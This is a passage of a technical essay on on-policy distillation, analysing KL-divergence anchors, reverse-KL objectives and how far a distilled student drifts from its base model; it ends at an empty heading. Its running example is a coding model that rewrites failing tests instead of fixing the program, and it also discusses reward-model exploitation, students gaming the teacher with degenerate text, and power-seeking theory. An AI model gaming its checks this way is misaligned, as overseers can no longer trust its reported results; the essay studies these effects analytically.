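# On-policy distillation as a replacement anchor to a teacher model

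## What an anchor does in post-training, and how a teacher came to serve as one

In on-policy distillation, a language model (the student) writes its own answers, and a second, fixed model (the teacher) supplies a training target for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers use the method late in training to move the skills of a large model into a small one or to merge several specialised models into one. Developers who trained language models by reinforcement learning long added a penalty for straying from the model they had started with. On-policy distillation has a penalty of the same form, but for straying from the teacher.

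An anchor is a fixed model that the training objective penalises the trained model for moving away from. The model at the start of training is a conservative anchor, because staying near it means changing little. A teacher may be a less conservative anchor, because developers have often trained it with reinforcement learning, and it may be far from its own starting point.

### The stages of training

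A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every possible answer. Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. All training after this stage is called post-training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on fixed example answers. Preference tuning uses people's judgements of which answer is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check the model's answers, for instance by comparing a final number or running unit tests.

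In reinforcement learning, the model samples complete answers, called rollouts, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy is the model being trained. "Base model" here means the model before the training under discussion. It may be purely pretrained or may already have had SFT or further training.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over answers y,

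KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

This is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under P and its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

Suppose a coding model receives a program that fails its tests. The base model tries to repair the program 99% of the time and rewrites the tests 1% of the time. After some training it does each half the time. Then

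KL(trained || base) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats,

KL(base || trained) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

The first figure is larger because it averages over what the trained model does, and half the time the trained model does something the base model hardly ever did. In distillation, KL(student || teacher) is called reverse KL, and KL(teacher || student) is called forward KL. The penalty in reinforcement learning, KL(policy || reference), is also a reverse KL.

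If training had instead removed the test-rewriting altogether, the reverse KL would be log(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, while the forward KL would be infinite. A reverse-KL penalty therefore strongly discourages new behaviour but does little to prevent the model from forgetting rare old behaviour.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

KL-penalised reinforcement learning maximises

average reward − β · KL(policy || reference),

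where the reference model is the anchor, usually the checkpoint at which training starts, and β is a positive number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes β as the price of moving away from the reference.

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few steps. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(policy/reference) − reward/β. The second term can go inside the logarithm, which gives log( policy / (reference · exp(reward/β)) ). The denominator does not sum to one, so one divides it by its sum over all answers, Z. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and this normalised distribution, minus log Z, and the policy cannot affect log Z. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments are equal. So the best policy is

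optimum(y) = reference(y) · exp( reward(y)/β ) / Z.

The reward reweights the reference model's probabilities. The odds between two answers are their odds under the reference multiplied by exp(reward difference/β), so answers that earn the same reward keep their original proportions. An answer with zero probability under the reference can never appear.

To see what β does, return to the coding model and take a reward of 1 when the tests pass and 0 when they fail. Suppose the bug is too hard to repair, so that only rewriting the tests earns the reward. The optimum then looks like this:

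| β | Factor on the odds of rewriting the tests | Share of answers that rewrite the tests | KL to the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 4.6 |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | practically 100% | 4.6 |

The last row matters most for practice, since *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value in RLVR and treats β = 1 as a stress test that pulls the model back towards its prior. At 0.04 the optimum all but ignores the base model's preference between a rewarded and an unrewarded answer. The reference still governs the choice among answers that the reward does not tell apart. (Real training may stop well short of the optimum, and some algorithms rescale rewards, so the table shows where the objective points, which need not be where a run ends.)

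### Why a small divergence limits changes in behaviour

Pinsker's inequality connects KL to behaviour. Take any set of answers, such as all those that rewrite tests or all those that refuse a request. The largest gap between the probabilities that two models can give to any such set is their total variation distance, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

A divergence of 0.02 nats thus guarantees that no behaviour changes in frequency by more than 10 percentage points. The bound is useful for limiting unforeseen side effects because nobody has to list the behaviours in advance. It holds for either direction of KL.

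Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, apply this to forgetting, the loss of performance on tasks outside the training data. They prove that the average score on any held-out task, scored from 0 to 1, changes by at most the average of √(2·KL) to the base model. (For such scores the bound could be half as large.) They also find that methods that move the model further from the base model cause more forgetting. But they measured that drift on prompts from the new task, whereas the theorem uses the KL on prompts from the held-out task, so the theorem doesn't imply this pattern.

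Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit on how much a probability can change once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, because its bound is then 1 or more. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) sets out, gives a bound of √(1 − exp(−KL)) instead. That bound always stays below 1, but at 2 nats it already allows a change of 93 percentage points.

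Long answers make this worse, because the divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. An average drift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens. At that point the inequality no longer rules anything out, although the model may have changed only its wording, in ways a user wouldn't care about.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives a limit on how far β lets a model diverge from the reference under idealised training by exact gradient ascent. The penalised objective never falls in such training, and the average reward, which cannot exceed 1, can rise by at most 1 − p, where p is its starting value. So β times the KL can also rise by at most 1 − p. A run that begins at the reference with 20% of answers accepted can drift by at most 0.8/β nats, whichever answers the verifier accepts. For β = 10 the limit is 0.08 nats,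 and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any behaviour can change by at most 20 percentage points. For β = 0.04 the limit is 20 nats, which is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing about behaviour.

### How the penalty came in, and why reasoning training dropped it

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the penalised objective to optimal control, and its use in fine-tuning language models to Ziegler and colleagues (2019). The objective was used early on in preference tuning, where the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people will like. The standard reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy maximising the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues,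 2025) explains more precisely that the reward model learns from answers the reference model wrote, so its scores are reliable only for similar answers, and the penalty keeps the policy producing those.

In March 2025, two papers on reasoning training dropped the KL penalty, for different reasons. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an open system that trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model that had only been pretrained, to solve competition mathematics. The system starts from GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the group, and removes its KL term. *DAPO* argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length may move far from its initial distribution anyway. This explains why the penalty would hinder training, but does not show that moving far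 is harmless.

Liu and colleagues, who propose a corrected version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, argue that the KL penalty is unnecessary when a rule checks the final answer. Such a rule is as accurate far from the reference model as near it, so the reward stays reliable as the policy moves away. Setting β, the weight on the penalty, to zero also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

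That seems right about what the rule checks, but it leaves out everything else, such as whether the model still follows instructions in other domains or declines dangerous requests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that with β = 0 the objective makes no reference to the base model, which can lead to forgetting. The two papers also offer few measurements on this point. DAPO's table shows the gains from 30 to 50 points on the AIME 2024 competition as techniques are added one at a time, but it has no row for removing the penalty. Liu and colleagues set β to zero throughout.

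Practice since then looks mixed. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs, removes the term, as DAPO did. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) still calls a penalty towards a reference policy a key ingredient of GRPO-type training, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) keeps one for image generation, with β between 0.01 and 0.02. These are research recipes, so they don't show what the largest developers do with their unreleased models.

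Some recipes keep the penalty but update the anchor during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results in preference tuning from periodically replacing the reference with the current policy than from lowering β. It also notes that if each stage converges, the policy after stage i is the one that a fixed reference would give with weight β/i, so ten stages permit as much change as one stage with a tenth of the penalty. An anchor restrains a model only relative to the anchor's current position, which matters a good deal when the anchor is a teacher.

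### The teacher in the place of the reference

*On-Policy Distillation*, which Thinking Machines Lab published in October 2025, presents the method as a combination of two others. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own rollouts, but gives it only one score per answer. SFT on a teacher's answers gives a signal at every token, but only in contexts the teacher wrote, so a student that makes an early mistake soon reaches contexts it never saw in training. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own rollouts, with a signal from the teacher at every token.

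In each training step, the student generates an answer. The teacher then computes, in a single forward pass, the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. The student's log-probability for a token minus the teacher's estimates the reverse KL at that token, and the negative of this difference is the token's reward. Training therefore makes tokens less likely when the teacher assigned them a much lower probability than the student did.

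Code for KL-penalised reinforcement learning already includes nearly all of this. It samples rollouts, runs a second model over them and penalises the difference in log-probabilities. Thinking Machines says its implementation can be a one-line change to such code: "we merely swap out the regularizer model."

Changing this line of code gives the second model a different role. In penalised reinforcement learning, the reward moves the policy away from its starting point, and the penalty for diverging from the reference model limits how far it moves. Thinking Machines uses no separate reward, so the teacher provides the whole training signal, and the student's base model no longer appears in the objective. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning beyond Teacher* that one can still write the objective as penalised reinforcement learning with any reference model, because the reference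 cancels out.

Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. This guarantees only agreement with the teacher. Suppose the teacher is the coding model from the third row of the table, which rewrites the tests 99.6% of the time. A student that matches it perfectly is zero nats from the teacher and, if it started from the same base model, 4.6 nats from that base.

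KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, but total variation distance does, so the student's total variation distance from the base model is at most its distance from the teacher plus the teacher's distance from the base. A teacher that has barely moved from the base is therefore nearly as good an anchor as the base. If the teacher has moved far, staying close to it does not guarantee that the student is close to the base.

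### Retargetability, and why the choice of anchor matters for safety

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives one reason to care. It considers procedures that take a parameter, such as a reward function, and yield the probability of ending in a given set of outcomes. Such a procedure is retargetable from one set, A, to another, B, if some permutation of the parameter (swapping which outcome gets which reward, say) turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. It is n-retargetable if, for every parameter setting, there are n such permutations whose results are all distinct. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among the permuted versions of any setting of an n-retargetable procedure, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

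Their first example is the video game Pac-Man, cut down to three endings: a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives to eat a cherry, or survives to eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death is the best outcome in two of them and survival in four, because survival leads to more endings. Staying alive keeps options open, which is what they mean by seeking power. The argument applies even to an agent that is not optimal, as long as changing the parameter can change the outcome. A "stubborn" chooser that picks the same outcome whatever the parameter is not retargetable, so the theorem does not cover it.

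The result is a count over parameter settings and does not predict which rewards people will choose. Turner and Tadepalli state that it does not prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. They speculate that better reinforcement learning will be more retargetable, since no reward can steer an algorithm towards an outcome it is too weak to find.

Their cases are games and simple choosers, so applying the definition to a language model under a KL penalty is an inference. The coding model discussed earlier could be trained with a reward of 1 for repairing the program and 0 for rewriting the tests, or with those values swapped. At the optimum, the swapped reward multiplies the base model's 1-to-99 odds of rewriting the tests by exp(1/β). Test-rewriting becomes the more common behaviour only if exp(1/β) exceeds 99, which requires β below about 0.22. With a larger β,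 the model mostly repairs programs under any reward between 0 and 1, so it is a stubborn chooser with respect to these two behaviours. At β = 0.04, or with no penalty, the reward determines which behaviour is more common.

So a strong fixed anchor limits how far a mistaken or malicious change of reward can redirect a policy. But it restricts good changes as well as bad ones. A penalty that stops a reward from raising the rate of test-rewriting from 1% to 99% equally stops it from raising the rate of correct proofs from 1% to 99%, which is presumably part of why the penalty was dropped from reasoning training. The anchor also preserves whatever the reference model does, including its faults.

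In plain on-policy distillation, the student has no task reward to change. Its behaviour depends on the choice of teacher, and the teacher's behaviour depends on the reward used to train it, perhaps without any penalty. Whether redirecting the teacher also redirects the student depends on how much the student picks up from the teacher.

When reinforcement learning has moved the teacher away from its base model, the student might copy all of that movement, since the objective is smallest when the two models agree. It might copy only part of it, because a student that trains on its own samples tends to stay near its starting point. Or the method itself might not restrain the student, so that the student drifts in ways that come from neither the teacher nor the base model.

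## The training objective and what it pulls the student towards

Two papers gave on-policy distillation of language models most of its present form. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general recipe that leaves the choice of divergence open. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) chose reverse KL and worked out how to minimise it over whole answers.

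### Generalized knowledge distillation

Older distillation methods train the student on a fixed set of texts, which leaves it unprepared for its own mistakes. Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), the method of Agarwal and colleagues, therefore takes some or all of its training text from the student. For an answer y, let D(y) be the divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token distributions, averaged over the positions in y. GKD minimises

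(1 − f) · average of D(y) over a fixed dataset + f · average of D(y) over the student's rollouts,

where f, the student data fraction, lies between 0 and 1. (The paper's own symbol for f is λ, which later work uses for something else.) At each step the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most f, the student writes the answers for that batch, and otherwise they come from the dataset. Either way, the teacher's probabilities at every position serve as the target.

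The divergence D can be forward KL, reverse KL or a generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence. The generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the teacher and the student each with a mixture of the two, and has a parameter that moves it from nearly forward KL to nearly reverse KL. Forward KL with f = 0 is ordinary supervised distillation.

Agarwal and colleagues distilled a T5 model of about 3 billion parameters into T5 models 4 to 38 times smaller, all of which had already had SFT. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy training improved the students 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as the older methods did, depending on the task. The main comparisons used forward KL for summarisation and arithmetic and a divergence close to forward KL for translation, so on-policy distillation did not begin as a reverse-KL method. Moving towards reverse KL made the students' answers less diverse, and the best divergence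 depended on the task.

The same paper contains an objective in which the teacher is openly an anchor:

(1 − α) · average reward − α · average of D(y) over the student's rollouts.

Here α sets the weight of distillation relative to the reward, and at α = 1 only distillation remains. Agarwal and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually uses the reverse KL to the initial model in place of the distillation term. They recommend reverse KL, or something close to it, for adapting existing code.

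### MiniLLM

Gu and colleagues argue for reverse KL because a small student cannot cover everything a large teacher might write. Forward KL penalises such gaps heavily, so a student trained with it spreads its probability widely and gives some of it to text the teacher would almost never produce. Reverse KL lets the student leave out some of the teacher's answers as long as those it does write are likely under the teacher.

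MiniLLM minimises the KL over whole answers with a policy gradient, the standard method of reinforcement learning. This led to three problems. The gradient was noisy, so MiniLLM computes part of it exactly by summing over the vocabulary. The objective favoured very short answers, so MiniLLM normalises for length. Small students also learned to write degenerate text that got high scores from the teacher, so MiniLLM samples each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student.

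In an ablation, a 125-million-parameter student trained with all three remedies scored 27.4 on the validation set by Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. It scored 17.4 without length normalisation and 22.3 without the teacher's share in the sampling. The reverse KL also fell in the two runs with a remedy removed, because the students had learned to produce repeated, short or meaningless strings to which the teacher gives high probability.

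A student can lower its reverse KL by repeating itself, because the teacher, like other language models, can assign a very high probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times in a row. A student that matched the teacher exactly would loop no more often than the teacher does, but a student can lower its KL a long way without matching the teacher. This qualifies Thinking Machines' claim that reverse KL is unhackable.

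Gu and colleagues also add an ordinary language-modelling loss on pretraining text to preserve performance on standard benchmarks. This loss pulls the student back towards its pretraining, which no term in plain on-policy distillation does.

### One training step

In Thinking Machines' recipe, the simplest in current use, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token. The score is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. It becomes the token's advantage, which in reinforcement learning sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages a choice. If the student gave a token probability 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the advantage is log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39. If the teacher gave it 0.8, the advantage is +0.69. The program treats the advantages as constants and doesn't differentiate through the sampling either.

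A single sampled token gives a noisy estimate of the KL at its position. Summing over the whole vocabulary removes this sampling noise but takes more computation (*KL for a KL*, 2026). Comparing only the k most likely tokens is a compromise, but it biases the estimate. The evidence on whether it improves results is mixed. In the experiments of *REVO* (2026), a top-k version did no better than the sampled token, whereas Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, got clearly better results with a version that renormalises both models over the teacher's top tokens.

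### Whole answers and single tokens

MiniLLM minimises the KL over whole answers, while GKD and Thinking Machines treat each position separately. Let c_t be the log of the student's probability for the token at position t minus the log of the teacher's. The KL over whole answers is the average of c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T over answers sampled from the student.

Changing the probability of the token at position t affects the cost at t and also all later costs, since the student goes on to write a different continuation. It cannot affect earlier costs. So the exact gradient is the average of

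Σ_t ( c_t + c_(t+1) + … + c_T ) · ∇ log student(y_t).

Fu and colleagues put a discount γ on the later terms, so the bracket becomes c_t + γ·c_(t+1) + γ²·c_(t+2) and so on. Setting γ = 1 gives the exact gradient, while γ = 0 leaves only c_t, which gives the update Thinking Machines uses. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this update as an unbiased estimate for the KL at a fixed position, but generally a biased one for the KL over whole answers.

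The reason for accepting the bias is to reduce noise. In the worst-case bounds of Fu and colleagues, the variance of the exact estimate grows with the fourth power of the answer's length, and that of the per-token estimate grows with the square. Making an answer ten times as long therefore raises the first bound by a factor of 10,000 and the second by a factor of 100. In their small synthetic task, the policy drifted without reliably reaching its target when the discount γ was 1. Thinking Machines tried discounts above zero and saw no improvement.

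If the student can match the teacher everywhere, the choice of γ does not change the optimum, since both versions of the KL are zero only when the two models agree. For a weaker student, γ can change the optimum considerably. Suppose the teacher opens a proof with algebra half the time and with geometry half the time. The student can copy the teacher's algebra perfectly, but opening with geometry always adds 3 nats to the KL over the rest of the proof. Minimising the KL over whole answers multiplies the odds of opening with geometry by exp(−3), so the student would choose geometry about 5% of the time. The per-token update ignores what follows the opening, so the student still chooses geometry 50% of the time, even though it cannot carry out that method as the teacher does.

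### The equivalence with KL-penalised reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues show how this objective relates to the penalised one in reinforcement learning. Take any reference model that gives some probability to every answer the student might write. Adding and subtracting its log-probability gives, with averages over the student's answers,

−KL(student || teacher)
= average of [ log teacher(y) − log student(y) ]
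= average of log( teacher(y) / reference(y) ) − average of log( student(y) / reference(y) )
= average of log( teacher(y) / reference(y) ) − KL(student || reference).

The last line is a reinforcement learning objective with reward log(teacher/reference) and a penalty, weighted by β = 1, for diverging from the reference. Maximising it is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the teacher.

The identity in the last line holds for every reference. The reference could be the base model, an unrelated model, or a uniform distribution over all strings of a given length, and the student's optimum and gradients would be the same, because the reward cancels the penalty for moving away from the reference. Plain on-policy distillation therefore has no separate pull towards the base model, which enters only as the point where training starts.

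With the teacher's own base model as the reference, the reward is the teacher's shift, log(teacher / teacher's base). If the teacher reached the optimum of a penalised objective with reward r and penalty β, then teacher(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and so

log( teacher(y) / base(y) ) = r(y)/β − log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it has no effect. A student that starts from the same base model and distils from this teacher is therefore optimising the teacher's original reward under the teacher's original penalty, and it ends up with the same restraint as the teacher.

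Many teachers were trained without a KL penalty. Yang and colleagues trained their own maths and coding teachers for 500 and 300 steps respectively with the penalty coefficient β set to zero. The formula has no finite answer in that case. The shift in such a teacher reflects the optimiser, the prompts and when training stopped, as well as the reward, and the student's objective does not separate these influences.

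### Weighting the teacher's shift

Yang and colleagues generalise the objective by putting a weight λ, the reward scaling factor, on the reward:

λ · average of log( teacher(y) / reference(y) ) − KL(student || reference).

By the same argument that gives the optimum of penalised reinforcement learning, the best student is

optimum(y) = reference(y) · ( teacher(y) / reference(y) )^λ / Z,

with Z again the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 this is the reference model and at λ = 1 the teacher. In between, the student takes over part of the shift. Above 1 it goes past the teacher in the same direction.

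Rearranging the objective shows where the base model's influence comes from. Up to its sign, it equals

λ · KL(student || teacher) + (1 − λ) · KL(student || reference),

which training minimises. With λ = 0.5, both models are anchors with equal weight. At λ = 1 the weight on the reference is zero, and above 1 it is negative, so the objective improves as the student moves away from the reference. The cost of a single token is then

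(log student − log teacher) + (λ − 1) · (log reference − log teacher).

(Yang and colleagues print this expression as an advantage to be maximised, which has the sign reversed.)

In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) work out what a student should converge to when it learns from several teachers. Under forward KL, the target is a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities, and under reverse KL it is a normalised geometric mean. The optimum above, with λ between 0 and 1, is also a geometric mean, taken over the teacher and the reference. In a geometric mean, a very low probability from one model can pull the result close to zero. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 65% and the base model gives it one in a million, equal weights leave it at about 0.1%, whereas an ordinary average would give 32.5%. So when the base model is in the objective,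 it mainly suppresses outputs it would almost never have produced.

They also suggest treating the starting model as an additional teacher, so that even distillation from one teacher becomes learning from two. They call this a modelling simplification. It describes training that includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Plain on-policy distillation has no such penalty, so results that rest on this assumption do not carry over to it.

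Di and colleagues show that when λ differs from 1, the geometric mean over whole answers differs from the geometric mean taken token by token. Suppose the teacher and the reference each begin with "Let" half the time and "Since" half the time. After "Let" they agree completely. After "Since" the teacher gives one continuation 99% and the other 1%, while the reference does the reverse. With λ = 0.5, averaging token by token keeps "Since" at 50%, but averaging over whole answers lowers it to about 17%, because the two models favor opposite continuations after it. Training with a discount of zero aims at the token-by-token target, so the formula for the optimum describes practice exactly only at λ = 1.

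### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the base model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only B earns a reward, of 1. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 multiplies B's weight by exp(2), or 7.39, and its optimum is a teacher with probabilities of about 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04. A student that starts from the same base model and reaches the optimum for a given λ ends up here:

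| λ | A | B | C | KL(student \|\| base), nats | β that would give the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | none (no movement) |
| 0.5 | 0.521 | 0.405 | 0.074 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.649 | 0.044 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.216 | 0.753 | 0.031 | 0.71 | 0.4 |

Setting λ is equivalent to changing the teacher's penalty from β to β/λ after the teacher has been trained. Halving λ removes more than three quarters of the KL, because for small shifts the KL grows roughly with the square of the shift. A stays seven times as likely as C in every row because both receive the same reward.

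### Students with a different base model

That last property depends on the two models having the same base. When a developer distils a large teacher into a small student, they usually don't. The gap between the teacher and the student's base model then splits into two parts:

log( teacher / student's base ) = log( teacher / teacher's base ) + log( teacher's base / student's base ).

The student differs from the teacher in two ways, and on-policy distillation pulls it towards the teacher on both. One is the teacher's shift during reinforcement learning. The other is the difference between the two base models, which comes from their size, their pretraining and any post-training before the reinforcement learning.

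Take a student whose base model gives A, B and C probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and let it distil from the teacher in the example. These are the targets for several objectives:

| Objective | A | B | C | KL to the student's base, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, reference = student's base | 0.503 | 0.327 | 0.170 | 0.24 |
| λ = 1, any reference | 0.307 | 0.649 | 0.044 | 0.97 |
| λ = 1.25, reference = teacher's base | 0.216 | 0.753 | 0.031 | 1.26 |
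| λ = 1.25, reference = student's base | 0.204 | 0.777 | 0.019 | 1.35 |
| Teacher's shift alone, added to the student's base | 0.305 | 0.451 | 0.244 | 0.41 |

A student that matches the teacher moves 0.97 nats from its own base, about twice as far as the teacher moved from its base. Of this, 0.47 nats come from the teacher's shift and 0.49 from the difference between the base models. C drops from 40% to 4%, although the reward never favored A over C. The teacher's base gave C less probability than the student's base did, and the student copied this. If the student had copied only the teacher's shift, C would be at 24% and the student would be only 0.41 nats from its base.

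A large distance between a distilled student and its base model is weak evidence that the student has inherited the effects of the teacher's reinforcement learning. When the student and teacher have different base models, the distance can also reflect that difference. Separating the two effects requires the teacher's base model, which outside developers often cannot get.

Yang and colleagues recommend using the teacher's base model as the reference when λ is above 1 and the student is smaller than the teacher. They call this reward correction, because they consider the ratio of the teacher to the student's base a noisier measure of what the reinforcement learning rewarded. Their objective is equivalent to (λ − 1) · average of log(teacher/reference) − KL(student || teacher), so the choice of reference affects only the extra push beyond the teacher. The correction keeps that push from magnifying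 the difference between the base models, which is why the student ends at 1.26 nats instead of 1.35, but it does not reduce the pull towards the teacher's pretraining.

### Why a real student stops short of the optimum

These targets describe where the objective pulls the student, but a real student gets part of the way there. The reason it stops matters, because only some reasons leave it near its base model.

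Reverse KL does very little for answers that the student hardly ever produces. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. On average, a small training step on the reverse KL changes a token's logit in proportion to

student's probability · ( token's advantage − average advantage ).

Because this push is multiplied by the student's probability for the token, it is tiny for tokens the student rarely produces. Suppose the teacher gives one of two tokens 65% and the student gives it one in ten thousand. The push on its logit is then about 0.001. Forward KL in the same context gives a push of about 0.65, the difference between the two probabilities. The effect is stronger with sampled tokens, because the token never appears in most batches and so its advantage is never computed. Thinking Machines therefore recommends SFT first where the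 student lacks relevant knowledge, and describes reverse KL training as a way to select among behaviours the student already has.

Experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest that this can matter more than size. Their student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, and their teacher was a reasoning model that other developers had made from the same checkpoint by SFT, so the student had the capacity to match the teacher. Yet sampled-token distillation raised the student's average score on five maths benchmarks only from 28.2 to 36.4, against the teacher's 56.0. Leaving out special tokens that the two models handle differently raised the score to 40.7, so part of the shortfall was a technical fault. Their best method reached 41.7, which closed a little under half of the gap. Students came much closer to their teachers when the teacher had been trained from the student's checkpoint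 by reinforcement learning, as in the work of Yang and colleagues. This is probably because such teachers mostly write text that the student would already sample now and then.

The teacher's guidance also gets worse as the student's answer gets longer. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to competition problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The longer the student's part was, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token. In their distillation runs, raising the maximum length from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens improved performance, but the gains levelled off around 16,000 and performance fell at 39,000. They argue that once the teacher's probabilities are nearly flat, the rest of the objective reinforces the student's existing tendencies.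 This seems backwards, because reverse KL to a flat distribution is smallest when the student's distribution is also flat, so minimising it would push the student towards more random text. In either case, late in a long answer the student is no longer learning what the teacher would do in a solution of its own.

The objective averages over the training prompts and contains no term for any others. A student distilled on mathematics can match the teacher there to within a small fraction of a nat, but how far its answers to medical questions move depends on how its weight changes generalise. This may matter little for related tasks. Thinking Machines trained a student on a single maths problem for 20 steps, and it roughly matched its teacher on the AIME 2024 competition. On prompts far from the training set, however, the objective doesn't anchor the student to either the teacher or the base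 model.

Developers also stop training early. Yang and colleagues ran 50 steps when the student and teacher were the same size and 100 when the student was smaller, and found that training longer could hurt generalisation. Stopping early leaves the student closer to its starting point than the optimum is, but how far it moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and developers don't set that distance in nats, as they in effect do with β.

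### Students that cannot match the teacher

A student that is too small to represent the teacher can only approximate it, and the divergence determines how. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, study this through entropy, which measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are. They separate the choice of divergence from whether the teacher or the student generates the text. The choice between forward and reverse KL only matters when there is a gap between student and teacher, because the two have the same optimum if the student can reach it, and their gradients agree to first order close to the teacher.

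They prove that with forward KL, the average entropy of a fully trained student exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining KL. Reverse KL usually makes the student more certain than the teacher, but in a toy model the student ended up less certain when the task became too hard. They saw no such reversal on average in their language-model experiments, though it could still occur in some contexts. They attribute the low entropy of on-policy distillation to the per-token reverse KL, not to the student writing its own text. A student that is more certain than its teacher has moved in a way the teacher did not, and it may well be further from the base model than the teacher is.

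Limited capacity can also produce behaviour that is common in neither model. For example, a coding teacher might be able to tell whether the program or the tests are at fault. When the program is wrong, it repairs the program 90% of the time, asks the user 9% of the time and rewrites the tests 1% of the time. When the tests are wrong, it rewrites them 90% of the time, asks the user 9% of the time and repairs the program 1% of the time. A small student that cannot tell the two situations apart must act the same way in both. If they are equally common, the student that minimises reverse KL uses the normalised geometric mean of the teacher's two distributions, so it asks the user 32% of the time, while the teacher asks only 9% of the time in either situation. Asking is harmless here, and perhaps even sensible, but the same calculation could make an unwanted behaviour more common.

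Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, give guarantees for students of this kind. Let L* be the smallest KL(student || teacher), over whole answers, that any student in a given finite class can achieve. It is zero if the class contains the teacher. They construct an algorithm that, after T rollouts with the teacher's full distribution at every position, returns a student whose KL is with high probability at most

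constant · B · ( L* + log(number of candidates / δ) / T ),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. The L* term is the price of limited capacity and does not shrink with more data. The other term is the price of limited data and does. B measures how unevenly the divergence can be spread, in that a large B allows a few answers to account for most of it. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor, if it is to learn equally fast from data.

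The bound can be very loose for long answers. If the KL at each position can be as high as 0.1 nats and an answer has 10,000 tokens, the conditions guarantee only that B is at most 1,000. If the teacher provides only the probability of the sampled token, as in Thinking Machines' recipe, the number of rollouts needed can grow by a further factor of up to the size of the vocabulary.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to the usual training methods, as a case with two candidate students shows. The good candidate is almost perfect on its own rollouts. The bad one often reaches a situation that the good one would rarely reach and would handle badly. The good one therefore looks worse when both are judged on the bad one's rollouts. If training starts from the bad candidate, every comparison uses its rollouts, so it is never replaced. The proposed algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to situations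 that the candidate under evaluation would rarely reach. Testing a practical version on language models is still future work.

This is a reason a student might stay near its starting point regardless of how good that starting point is. Their theory also does not require the student's own rollouts. With the teacher's full distributions, text written by the teacher gives the same guarantee, as long as each answer's contribution to the loss is capped. All of these bounds limit the student's distance from the teacher, not from its own base model.

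## How Qwen3 and later models use on-policy distillation

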